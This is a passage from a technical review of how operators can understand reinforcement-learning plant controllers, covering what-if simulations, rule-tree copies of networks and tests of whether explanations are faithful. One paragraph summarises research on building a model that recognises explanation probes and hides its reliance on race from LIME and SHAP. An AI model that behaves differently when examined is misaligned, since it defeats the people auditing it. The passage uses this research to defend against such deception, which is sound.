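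Large penalties don't always dominate, though. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that the crash penalty had hardly any influence near the ground. Small extra rewards for speed and position, included in the simulator to help training, governed nearly every decision. An engineer would want to know that, but an operator could easily take a short safety bar to mean that the plant was far from its limit. The display needs a separate gauge showing how far the plant is from the limit, in units of pressure or temperature.

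## Can the operator test a different move first?

A what-if query lets the operator compare a proposed move with the controller's own. A computer simulates the plant under each move, and the screen shows the predicted trends side by side, whereas reward bars compare moves in points. This suits the way people ask for explanations. Miller reports that people ask "Why P rather than Q?", not just "Why P?", often because they expected Q and were surprised by P. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned to ask if they could stop the AI were in roughly that position.

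Researchers call this kind of answer a counterfactual, but they also use the word for a similar state in which the controller would have acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) uses it in this second sense, for example for a slightly higher pressure at which the compressor would have stayed off. Such a counterfactual describes the controller's rule, while a what-if query changes the move and shows what the plant would do.

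### Running the query

Kim and colleagues built such a query for the four tanks. In one example, the user asks what would happen if pump 1 were set to 2.5 volts. The computer starts from the state at 4,000 seconds, holds the new voltage for 200 seconds, returns control to the policy and compares the result with the original run.

In a simulator the computer already knows the state. In a plant it has to estimate whatever the instruments miss. Galan, De Prada and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time reconciled simulation as decision support tool for process operation*, describe a tool for the hydrogen network of the Petronor refinery in Spain, which links 18 plants. The tool looks back over a window of $N$ samples and searches for the starting state $\hat z$ and the unmeasured disturbances $w$ that minimise

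$$\lVert \hat z_{t-N}-\bar z_{t-N}\rVert_P^2+\sum_i\lVert\Delta w_i\rVert_Q^2+\sum_i\lVert y_i-y_{m,i}\rVert_R^2$$

The first term penalises a starting state far from the previous estimate $\bar z$, the second penalises sudden jumps in the disturbances, and the third penalises a mismatch between the measurements $y$ and the model's values $y_m$. Engineers choose the weights $P$, $Q$ and $R$. The tool then simulates from the start of the window to the present, and on into the future with any moves the operator wants to test.

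In one of their cases, a unit's feed becomes richer in sulphur and its hydrogen demand rises by 15%. The purity of the recycled gas falls below its lower limit of 77%. The tool simulates three futures: no action, more gas through a purifying membrane, and more high-purity hydrogen from the supply. It also calculates the profit from each, and the membrane turns out to be the better remedy. (Galan and colleagues changed some figures or plant layouts for confidentiality.)

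Fitting the model to the measurements can also build an instrument's error into the model. *MIRROR PLANT On-line Plant Simulator and its Applications*, by Fukano, Yokoyama and Yahata, describes a simulator that follows a live plant and can adjust a heat exchanger's heat-transfer coefficient until the calculated outlet temperature matches the measured one. If the thermometer has drifted, the simulator will match the false reading by changing the coefficient as if the exchanger had fouled, and both simulated futures will start from the wrong state.

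### Who controls afterwards

The operator's move has to end at some point in the simulation, and what happens next can change the answer. Take the one-variable process from earlier, $y(k+1)=0.9\,y(k)+0.1\,u(k)$, steady at its target of 10 with a limit of 12. The operator asks about raising the input from 10 to 20. Suppose the controller puts the input back to 10 whenever it resumes.

| How long the input stays at 20 | Highest value of $y$ |
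|---|---|
| One step, then the controller resumes | 11.0 |
| Two steps, then the controller resumes | 11.9 |
| Three steps, then the controller resumes | 12.7 |
| Throughout | Rises towards 20 |

The first two queries make the move look safe because the simulated controller steers the plant away from the limit. No controller would do this if the operator had really taken over. The scores behind reward bars have the same weakness, since they also assume that the controller resumes control after the move.

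Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) encountered this problem with a simulated car on a highway in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. Their program forced the car to make one different move and then let its policy drive. At first they picked moments when the policy scored its best move far above the alternative. The policy then tended to steer the car back to its original path, so the two futures looked almost identical. They changed how they picked the moments and suggested that future work force a whole sequence of moves. Kim and colleagues do this by holding the voltage for ten steps, but the policy still takes over afterwards.

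In van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, the handover is gradual. They add a bonus $Q_I$ to the learned scores $Q_t$ for the moves the user asked about:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

The simulated agent then picks the move with the best combined score. The rewards behind the bonus are multiplied by $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the simulated state and the starting state and $\sigma$ is a setting. This factor is 37% at a distance of $\sigma$ and 2% at $2\sigma$. On a plant, the learned controller would therefore step in sooner the further the operator's move pushed the process from where it started. Van der Waa and colleagues consider it an advantage that the agent can depart from the user's moves when that brings more reward in the long run. That may be an advantage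 for explaining the agent, but it makes the method poor at predicting what would happen if the operator took over.

What the simulation should show after the test move depends on what the operator intends. If they want to nudge a valve and hand it back, it should show the policy resuming. An operator who is about to take over should instead see the valve stay where they put it, with only the loops and interlocks that would still be running. This second prediction is too pessimistic in one way, because a person would react, but it shows how long the operator has before they must act, which is three steps in the example. The display could draw both predictions, as long as it labels them.

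Some plants hand over to another automatic controller, and their simulations should use that controller. Kim and colleagues support a version of this by letting the user ask about replacing the policy with an on-off controller. Their "conservative" option is less realistic. With a setting of 0.3, each new voltage covers 30% of the gap between the previous voltage and the one the policy originally chose. The simulated pumps therefore follow a smoothed copy of the original moves, whereas a cautious operator would react to the levels that the slower moves produce.

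### What people learned from two futures

Amitai and colleagues also tested their display on people. They trained three cars to give different weights to changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four short scenes for each car and judged which of two goals it gave more weight. In the what-if version, a red outline showed where the car would have gone over the next few steps if it had started with its second-best move. The first study gave each of 115 people one type of display, and the second gave 49 people all three types of explanation.

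| Display | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | Not tested |
| Both futures | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both futures and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination of futures and bars was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies (p < 0.001), and the futures and the bars did not differ significantly. In the second study the combination was always shown last, so practice may have helped, but the first study doesn't have that problem. The scores for single explanations are harder to interpret. Amitai and colleagues call them better than random, but their sample question has only two answers, so guessing would score 50%. Either the real questions offered more options or participants given a single explanation did no better than chance.

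Participants were about equally confident whether they were right 42% or 64% of the time. Their average confidence ratings were between 3.8 and 4.04 out of 5 for all three explanations in both studies, with no significant differences. In the second study, 57% ranked the two futures first and 53% ranked the combination last, although the combination had helped them most. Goillau's reactor operators also did better with a forecast they thought was of little practical use.

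The participants were online volunteers who judged a car's preferences and never had to take control of it. The other evidence is even weaker for a control room, because it comes from a survey that measured only which explanations people preferred. Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 people, who mostly preferred explanations of a whole strategy to explanations of a single action.

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict an agent's next step in a maze. Some explanations described everything the agent would do, while others described only how its behaviour differed from a policy that participants had memorised. The complete descriptions generally worked better when they were the same size or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. This suggests plotting both forecasts in full instead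 of a single curve of their difference, though the study compared descriptions of whole policies, not forecasts.

### What control rooms have

The idea of running what-if queries from live data is at least twenty years old. *A New Paradigm for Process Operator Training and Guidance* (Wu, Cutler and colleagues, 2006) describes a training simulator for part of an Equistar chemical plant that could also go on-line and advise operators, using screens that copied the operator's console. The Mirror Plant simulator, which Fukano and colleagues tested on a working chemical plant, copies the setpoints and tuning of the control loops as well as the measurements. To reproduce a learned controller, it would need to copy the network and any memory the network carries.

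Galan and colleagues, who include a member of the refinery's staff, say that the use of simulation for operating decisions "has not spread very much". They attribute this partly to simulators that run off-line, separately from other tools, and predict only steady conditions. Elnawawi and colleagues found that control engineers had built their own spreadsheets to simulate the MPC's optimizer. Such a spreadsheet can show where the plant would settle after a limit change, but not whether it would cross another limit on the way.

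Vendors have worked on this too. An Emerson blog post describes viewing a control strategy in "simulate mode", but from the engineering environment and for troubleshooting. An Emerson patent application by Kepart, Cheng and Thompson (2021) describes a look-ahead simulation for operators that is built into the control system.

Water utilities seem to be further along. The American Water Works Association's page *Digital Twins* says that models in the control room can test responses to fires, pipe breaks and power cuts. A digital twin here is a model of the system that is kept up to date with live data. Operators can ask engineers to run scenarios before or during an emergency, so they don't always run the model themselves. Wastewater Digest's *Getting digital twins right in wastewater operations* calls emergencies the most compelling reason to buy a digital twin.

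No account from 2025 or 2026 seems to show an operator running a what-if query on a learned controller in a working plant. The closest is Kim and colleagues' work on a simulated rig.

### When the query shares the controller's model

A query is most useful when the controller is wrong, which often happens because its model is wrong. In the forecasting example, the gain was 1 in the model and 1.5 in the plant. Suppose the controller uses that model too. It would hold the input at 10, but the operator, who has noticed the process running high lately, wants to hold the input at 7.

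| Input | Final value in the controller's model | Final value in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (controller) | 10 | 15 |
| 7 (operator) | 7 | 10.5 |

The controller's model predicts that the operator's move will end 3 below target and the controller's move will reach it exactly. In the plant, the operator's move ends close to target and the controller's ends well above the limit of 12. A real controller would cut its input as measurements came in, but the query would still have shown the wrong move as better at the start.

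With MPC this agreement is guaranteed. If the controller chose $u^{*}$ because it minimises the cost $J_M$ on model $M$, then every permitted alternative $u$ satisfies

$$J_M(u)\ge J_M(u^{*})$$

so a query with the same model, objective and time window can never show the operator a better move. A learned policy is a little different, because training may have missed the best moves. A query on the training simulator can therefore expose a policy that learned badly, but it can't expose a simulator that is wrong. Kim and colleagues used the same benchmark simulator for both jobs. Wu and colleagues built their simulator from the test data behind the plant's existing MPC, so any error in those data would affect both.

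*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* computes the controller's scores from the controller's own predictions of the future. Comparing those predictions for two moves shows accurately why the controller prefers one, but provides no separate check on what the plant would do. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for alternative actions with better outcomes, so the operator would not have to think of one. If the model is flawed, though, such a search will tend to pick the moves whose outcomes the model overestimates most.

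A shared model is good enough when the operator disagrees with the controller about priorities rather than about how the plant behaves. An operator who knows that a downstream tank is closing for repair may accept a worse score to get a lower flow, and the query can show how much worse the score would be.

A second model helps with disagreements about the plant if engineers built it differently from the first. Galan and colleagues use equations for reactors, membranes and separators, whereas an industrial MPC usually has a linear model fitted to data. In the example, a second model with a gain of 1.4 would forecast 14 for the controller's move and 9.8 for the operator's, and the conflict with the first model would be obvious on the screen. To help decide between them, the computer could start both models from the plant's state an hour ago, replay the moves that people and controllers have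 made since, and check which model ends closer to the plant's current state.

Even a second model may not be fully independent. Galan and colleagues deliberately kept theirs consistent with the refinery's economic optimizer, so it is a poor check on the optimizer. Both models may rely on the same faulty thermometer, and neither will include a leak that nobody knows about. Published accuracy figures also need care, because they may come from simulations. Galan and colleagues report that most of their estimation errors were below 10%, but they simulated the test upsets so that they would know the true values. Errors on the real refinery could be larger.

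### Answers in time

On an ordinary PC, the tool took an average of 26 seconds per sample for a single plant and 40 seconds for a simplified network. Wu and colleagues report a simulator that ran 100 to 200 times faster than real time, so simulating the next two hours would take 36 to 72 seconds. That is fast enough for a slow change in a refinery's hydrogen supply but would be too slow for the compressed-air system, whose controller looks only 25 seconds ahead.

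The operator also needs time to think of a move, enter it, read the result and act. If each step in the one-variable example lasts a minute, the input of 20 takes the process over its limit within three minutes, which leaves time for perhaps one query. Running a second model or a range of disturbances adds to the wait unless the computer can run them in parallel. Van der Waa and colleagues raise the amount of computation as a concern for large problems. Amitai and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating all their futures in advance, which isn't possible for an upset that hasn't happened yet.

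The plant computer could still test one move in advance by simulating every minute what would happen if the operator switched to manual now and changed nothing. The screen would always show the first limit the plant would reach and how long it would take to get there.

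## Can the network be replaced by rules an operator can read?

What-if queries, attributions and reward bars leave the network as opaque as before. Engineers can also fit a simpler controller, such as a set of rules, that imitates the network and that a person can read directly. Researchers call this distillation, and the result is a surrogate controller. One rule for the four tanks might be "If $h_1$ is well below its setpoint and the tank above it is less than half full, run pump 2 at 8 volts."

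### Copying a controller

The surrogate is usually a decision tree. Starting at the top, the computer compares one reading with a threshold, takes the left or right branch, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf, which gives the move. Each leaf therefore corresponds to one rule. Some trees have a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed move. Other surrogates use a single formula instead of a tree, or fuzzy rules, which blend into one another so that the move changes gradually.

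The obvious way to make a copy is to run the network, record its states and moves, and fit a tree to the recording. This often fails. If the network always holds a level between 4.8 and 5.2 metres, the recording has no examples at 5.5. A slightly inaccurate copy will sooner or later let the level reach 5.5, and its move there is a guess. An algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) fills in the missing examples:

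1. Run the network on a simulated plant, record its states and moves, and fit a tree.
2. Let the tree run the simulated plant and record the states it reaches.
3. Compute the move the network would have made in each of those states, and add these corrections to the data.
4. Fit a new tree to all the data and go back to step 2.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 copies of various kinds and found that DAgger beat plain copying on simple control tasks and simulated robots. But DAgger takes its corrections from the network, so they are no better than the network's own decisions, and the network may never have trained at 5.5 metres either.

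Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on DAgger with VIPER, which also uses the critic. VIPER gives each recorded state $s$ a weight

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected reward if the network stays in control and $\min_a Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after the worst possible move. States with a large weight appear more often in the data for the next tree, so the tree spends its branches where a mistake would be expensive. In the video game Pong, VIPER matched the network's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes (branching points and leaves), while DAgger needed 7,967.

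### When 95% agreement is misleading

Suppose the recording has 1,000 states, of which 50 are close to a high-pressure limit. Two copies each agree with the network in 950 states. The first copy's mistakes are spread evenly, so only two or three are near the limit. The second copy makes all 50 of its mistakes near the limit. If a wrong move loses 0.1 points in an ordinary state and 100 near the limit, the first copy loses about 255 points and the second loses 5,000. If VIPER weighted each state by the loss from a wrong move there, it would raise the near-limit states from 5% of the data to 98%.

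Bastani and colleagues prove that, of two copies, the one that agrees more often with the original policy can perform worse. In their example, the best policy walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a prize. A copy that always walks left differs from it at only one step but earns nothing. Another copy always walks right, so it disagrees at almost every step, but it reaches a prize at the other end that is less than one point smaller.

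*Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) measured the same problem when copying a critic instead of a policy. Each leaf of a linear model U-tree has a linear formula that predicts a move's score, and the controller picks the move with the highest predicted score. On a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the network averaged −126 points. The tree with the smallest prediction error (0.18) averaged −179, while a U-tree with an error of 0.47 averaged −155. Liu and colleagues explain that the more accurate tree fitted the network's whole training history equally, including many poor moves from early in training.

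Mitrai (2025), in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, found something similar with copies of an MPC for a simulated chemical reactor. A tree with linear leaves had a third of the prediction error of a single formula (0.42 against 1.27). But when each copy ran the reactor, the tree's total tracking error was 89% higher than the MPC's, while the formula's was 32% higher. Mitrai's own method, a tree with a nonlinear formula in each leaf, came within 1.9% of the MPC's error, but this result comes from one simulated run of a reactor with a single state, the concentration.

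VIPER's weights help only if the critic's value estimates reflect the danger. The four-tank reward has no term for overflow, so the risk of overflow would not lead VIPER to give a nearly full tank extra weight. Engineers should therefore measure agreement separately in a band around each limit, using simulated upsets if the ordinary recording has too few examples.

### A copy for display or a copy for control

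A surrogate's rules can be shown on the screen while the network keeps running the plant, or the surrogate can run the plant itself. In the first case, the rules may misdescribe the network, as any post-hoc explanation may. If the surrogate runs the plant, its rules are the true explanation of each move because the controller has no other basis for it.

Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for a simplified Pong into a tree of 31 nodes, which also played perfectly in tests. A verification program then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss it, a fault the network did not have. A display based on the tree would therefore have shown a failure that the network wouldn't make. If the tree had replaced the network as the controller, the fault would have been real, but engineers could have found and repaired it. Bastani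 and colleagues did so by adding one branch at the top of the tree, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

A tree can also outperform the network it was copied from. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) report that a copied tree scored 233 in a simulated moon landing, while the original network scored 149. They suggest that the simpler tree generalised better. An engineer would happily deploy that tree, but it would be a poor guide to the network's behaviour.

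A copy can also perform almost as well as the network while choosing quite different settings. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) distilled controllers into decision trees for a simulation of the liquid cooling at the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee. The trees for the server cabinets earned only 1.6% less reward than the network, but their coolant temperature setpoints differed from the network's by 4.4°C on average. Naug and colleagues call this error reasonably low, but their rule-based comparison controller only moves that setpoint between 18 and 30°C, so an operator using the tree to predict the network's setpoints would often be wrong by a large margin.

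If engineers do display a simpler copy of the network, the computer can run both and hide the copy's rule whenever their actions differ by more than a set amount. This check doesn't detect when the copy chooses the same action for different reasons. In the power-grid study mentioned earlier, simpler models imitated the network's actions while relying on different inputs.

### How long the rules get

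The table gives the number of rules (leaves) in several copies. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Rules | Copy's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (Bastani and colleagues) | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Running robot (Bastani and colleagues) | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Running robot (Ringer and Tokic) | Up to 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Moon landing with continuous thrust (Ringer and Tokic) | 1,024 | 236 | 262 |
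| The same tree after pruning | 32 | 206 | 262 |
| Cooling tower (Naug and colleagues) | 848 | 370 | 397 |
| Server cabinets, two trees (Naug and colleagues) | 830 and 1,993 | 1,695 | 1,722 |

Naug and colleagues describe their trees as much less complex than the network, which has about 9,600 parameters, but the trees were too big to print in the paper. An operator could still follow a single decision, because the cooling-tower tree needs at most 17 comparisons for any move. Its first five or six levels mostly use the outdoor wet-bulb temperature and the temperature of the water leaving the tower, as an engineer would expect. Following one path explains that move, but it doesn't show the operator what the controller will do in other conditions.

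Pruning can make a tree much shorter. Ringer and Tokic's best method removes the branches that the controller uses least, and restores a branch if the average score falls too far. On a plant, the least-used branches are likely to be the ones for upsets, and the score check protects them only if the test runs include those upsets. The scores were also erratic. The landing tree scored 164 with 126 rules, which was worse than its score with 32.

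Better algorithms may find smaller trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not have the best possible balance of size and performance. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), the trees that copy the network have only 3 to 31 branching points. The method adds branches where they are useful, one region at a time, instead of filling every level. Over a 14-day test, asymmetric trees with enough branching points came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size.

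Short trees with fixed moves have a mechanical drawback, because the move jumps whenever a reading crosses a threshold. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree balancing a pole on a cart can't hold it perfectly upright as the network does, and pushes alternately left and right instead. On a plant, that would wear out a valve. Formulas in the leaves give smoother moves, but they may be hard to read. In one region of Mitrai's tree, the flow into the reactor is

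$$71.983+1.088e^{x}-0.407x^2e^{x}+0.421xe^{1/x}$$

where $x$ is the concentration. Over the whole region this comes to 75 litres a minute, and a display should simply print that number.

### Recipes and simple loops

Engineers can start with a readable controller and use reinforcement learning to choose its settings, which avoids having to copy a network into rules. Many batch processes follow an operating recipe, a sequence of steps such as "feed at this rate until the level reaches that value", with PID loops carrying out each step. Brandner and Lucia applied this idea to a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*.

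The recipe has three phases and 14 parameters, which set how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to hold, how strongly the temperature controller reacts, and when each phase ends. Before each phase, a network chooses that phase's parameters based on the state of the reactor. It therefore makes only 14 decisions per batch, whereas an ordinary policy makes one at every time step.

Training levelled off within 40,000 iterations. If each iteration sets one parameter, that is roughly 2,900 batches, which is modest for reinforcement learning but far too many for a real reactor. The three recipe controllers, trained with different rewards, broke no constraints in 50 test batches and finished on average more than an hour sooner than a recipe with fixed, manually chosen settings. A nonlinear MPC with an exact model of the reactor finished batches even faster.

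Direct reinforcement learning did badly. Brandner and Lucia trained 288 policies to set the feed and cooling directly, and only 58 completed all 50 batches within the five-hour limit. The best of these broke constraints in 1.54% of the recorded states and was slower than the manual recipe. The comparison is reasonably fair because both methods went through the same search over training settings, though the recipe also contained expert knowledge that the direct policies lacked. Brandner and Lucia have not yet tried the method on a real reactor.

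For an operator, the recipe is a big improvement on a bare policy. The screen can show the current feed ramp, the temperature setpoint and the condition that will end the phase, which are the instructions the loops are actually following. Someone who takes over can keep the same settings or return to the manual recipe. The operator still can't see why the network chose those 14 particular numbers, but this matters less when experts have approved the range for each one.

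The same approach works for single loops. Technicians usually tune a PID loop by raising its gain until it oscillates, then cutting the gain by about half. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* calls learned tuning of an existing loop the least invasive of the four arrangements it reviews. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) used reinforcement learning to find good settings on a simulated industrial benchmark and gave them to a plain PID controller. Gu, who works for an industrial AI company, reports that this controller performed as well as the best learned controller and was more reliable. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes a closer combination by Bloor and colleagues, who build the PID structure into the policy network.

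If the tuning stops before the loop goes into service, an ordinary PID panel is enough for the operator. If a network keeps changing the gains, the same error can produce a different valve movement from one day to the next, so the panel should also show the current gains and when they last changed.

### Should only readable controllers run a plant?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would make the model unnecessary, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. This is a strong argument against displaying a decision tree that copies the network while the network keeps control. If engineers trust the tree to explain the network's actions near the plant's operating limits, they should at least consider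 letting it run the plant.

Rudin also disputes that readable models generally perform worse. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin later proved that a small tree can always solve a certain kind of maze perfectly. Kohler and colleagues object that the tree's branches combine several readings, and that nobody showed that people could follow them. But their experiments partly support Rudin, since simpler policies sometimes did as well as complex ones or better. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that readable programs could drive a simulated racing car more smoothly than networks and adapt more easily to conditions outside their training.

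The case against a general rule is mostly about size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can't work through a deep VIPER tree, even though a computer can always list the conditions behind a move. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of inputs best predicted how simple a good policy could be. None of their simpler policies solved a game with 180 inputs, and the refinery controller described earlier has 108 variables. They also found that the best kind of policy depended on the task, and that a small network can take less space to write out than a deep tree.

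In process plants, readable rules look strongest where engineers already have a recipe or control loop to build on, because the rules then sacrifice little performance and operators know the format. For a large unit with many interacting variables, verification by engineers would be the main reason to prefer a tree of 2,000 rules. How many rules an operator could use during an upset is unknown. Ringer and Tokic counted leaves, and Kohler and colleagues measured computing time and program size, but neither group tested its policies on people.

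A short tree might be more useful as a fallback than as an explanation. The landing tree with 32 rules kept 78% of the network's score, which is too low to describe the network well. But a plant could switch to a tree like that when the network malfunctions. The operator would then supervise a controller with known rules instead of moving every valve by hand.

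## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is true of the controller?

An operator can check a forecast by waiting to see if it comes true, but someone has to test a bar chart of causes deliberately, because nothing the plant does later will disprove the claim that pressure drove the controller's last move.

### Sensible and true

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. An engineer who looks at an explanation can only judge whether a sensible controller would work that way.

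Suppose a policy learned to set a cooling valve by the time of day because the feed in its simulator was always warmest in the afternoon. Any engineer would think it looked right to explain the valve setting by feed temperature, but that explanation would be false, and the true explanation, the time of day, would look absurd. Conditional Shapley attribution, described earlier, could give the temperature much of the credit because the two inputs carry the same information.

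Work on process control still tends to check whether explanations are plausible. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) explains the settings that an optimizer recommends for an industrial grinding machine. Two process engineers and a specialist in the machine gave informal feedback and found the explanations helpful and accurate. The paper also compares its fast Shapley estimates with slower standard ones, and the correlation is above 0.99 for all but one of the single-number inputs. This is a good check of the arithmetic, but estimates that agree can still mislead a reader about what the optimizer would do if an input changed.

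### Forty-six claims about video games

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, the standard reference on this problem in reinforcement learning, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined saliency maps of agents that play Atari video games. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. All 46 treated a bright area as the thing the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. One paper reported that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its goal.

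Only three of the claims came with any further experiment. In one case, the maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so the researchers put an extra pellet beside the route. The agent went past without eating it.

Atrey and colleagues then wrote three claims of their own that an experiment could refute. They tested the claims by changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new screen, whereas saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels.

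The first claim was about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The map often lights up around a tunnel through the bricks, and people had concluded that agents aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel was still there, but the highlight faded when the bricks moved one way and grew when they moved the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original highlight. The highlight is therefore not a reliable sign that the agent is aiming at a tunnel, though the agent may still aim at some, since the study measured the map and not where the agent sent the ball.

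The second claim concerned the displayed score in Amidar, a maze game. The score was bright on the map almost all the time, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it every few steps, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent's reward changed in every case, typically because it died early, while the brightness of the score stayed almost the same. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how it mattered or how much harm a wrong score would do. For one type of map, the correlations between the change in brightness and the change in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but its table shows that only one is insignificant. The main finding still holds because the correlations are weak either way.

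The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. One type of map gave this some support in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship disappeared for four of the five. Engineers who check an explanation only against recorded plant data could be misled in the same way.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot explain it on their own. A plant controller should be easier to test than a game agent because its inputs are usually named readings rather than thousands of pixels.

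### Explanations that ignore the network

A year earlier, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had tested in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether the maps depended on the network at all. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps even after all the trained weights were gone. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. Plain gradient maps did change. Integrated gradients still showed a bird's outline after several layers had become random, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled. On a plant display, the same fault would appear as long bars in the usual places but pointing the wrong way.

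This test is easy to run on any attribution display. If a random network gives the same bars as the real controller, the display is useless. Passing is weaker evidence than failing. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), both plain gradients and Guided BackProp passed a version with specially designed tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a noisy method can score well because its output keeps changing. It also found that randomizing the top layers leaves some of the network's activity nearly intact, so a good explanation may correctly stay similar. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) adapts the test to time series, the kind of data a plant records, and warns that there too saliency may stay stable while accuracy drops.

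Someone can also build a model so that explanations of it are misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) started with classifiers that made decisions purely on race or gender. SHAP and LIME (a method that fits a simple model around one case) both change the inputs and observe the output, and many of the changed inputs look nothing like real records. The researchers therefore added a detector, so that the model used race when a record looked real and an irrelevant feature when it looked artificial. With data on criminal defendants in Florida, this moved race out of first place in SHAP's ranking for 84% of cases and in LIME's for all of them.

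Sabotage is probably a minor worry for a plant owner, but the trick exploits a weakness also found in controllers built without intent to deceive, whose response to unrealistic inputs may be arbitrary. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that SHAP's ranking also depends on how engineers encode an input, for example as an exact value or as a range, and that a vendor could choose the ranges to make a feature look unimportant.

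### Newer tests on learned agents

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up saliency over whole objects, averaged it over many screens, and then changed the game to test whether the saliency reflected what the agents relied on. In Breakout, agents trained with two algorithms had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, and agents trained with two others had about 20%. Recolouring the bricks cut the first group's scores almost to zero at times during training and barely affected the second group. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on either group.

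The averaged maps therefore showed which agents would fail, something the game scores could not show. This conflicts less with the older results than it might seem to, because Beylier and colleagues tested the simple claim that an agent relies on an object, while most of the claims Atrey and colleagues collected were detailed stories about what an agent was doing.

There is still no agreed test. Qing and colleagues noted in their survey that the field lacked standard criteria for evaluating explanations. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues showed that earlier Shapley explanations of learned agents often failed to separate an agent's behaviour from predictions of its results, and that none explained the results themselves. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) checks written rules against a recording of the agent and counts the states that no rule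 covers. That count would be useful for a plant display too.

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that an explanation of a complex network can be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell", because nobody knows the network's true inner workings. They have rebuilt the Atari console in software, where every operation is known, so that researchers can test explanation methods on it. So far they have tested gradients on the path from joystick to screen. Their argument is convincing for claims about what a network computes internally but goes too far for most claims on an operator's screen. For example, "this move depends on the pressure" implies that the move would change if the pressure did, and anyone with a copy of the policy can check this by changing the pressure input.

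The result can depend on exactly what they try. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Take a controller that uses the higher of two thermometers, $A$ and $B$, plus half of a flow $F$:

$$\text{move}=\max(A,B)+0.5F$$

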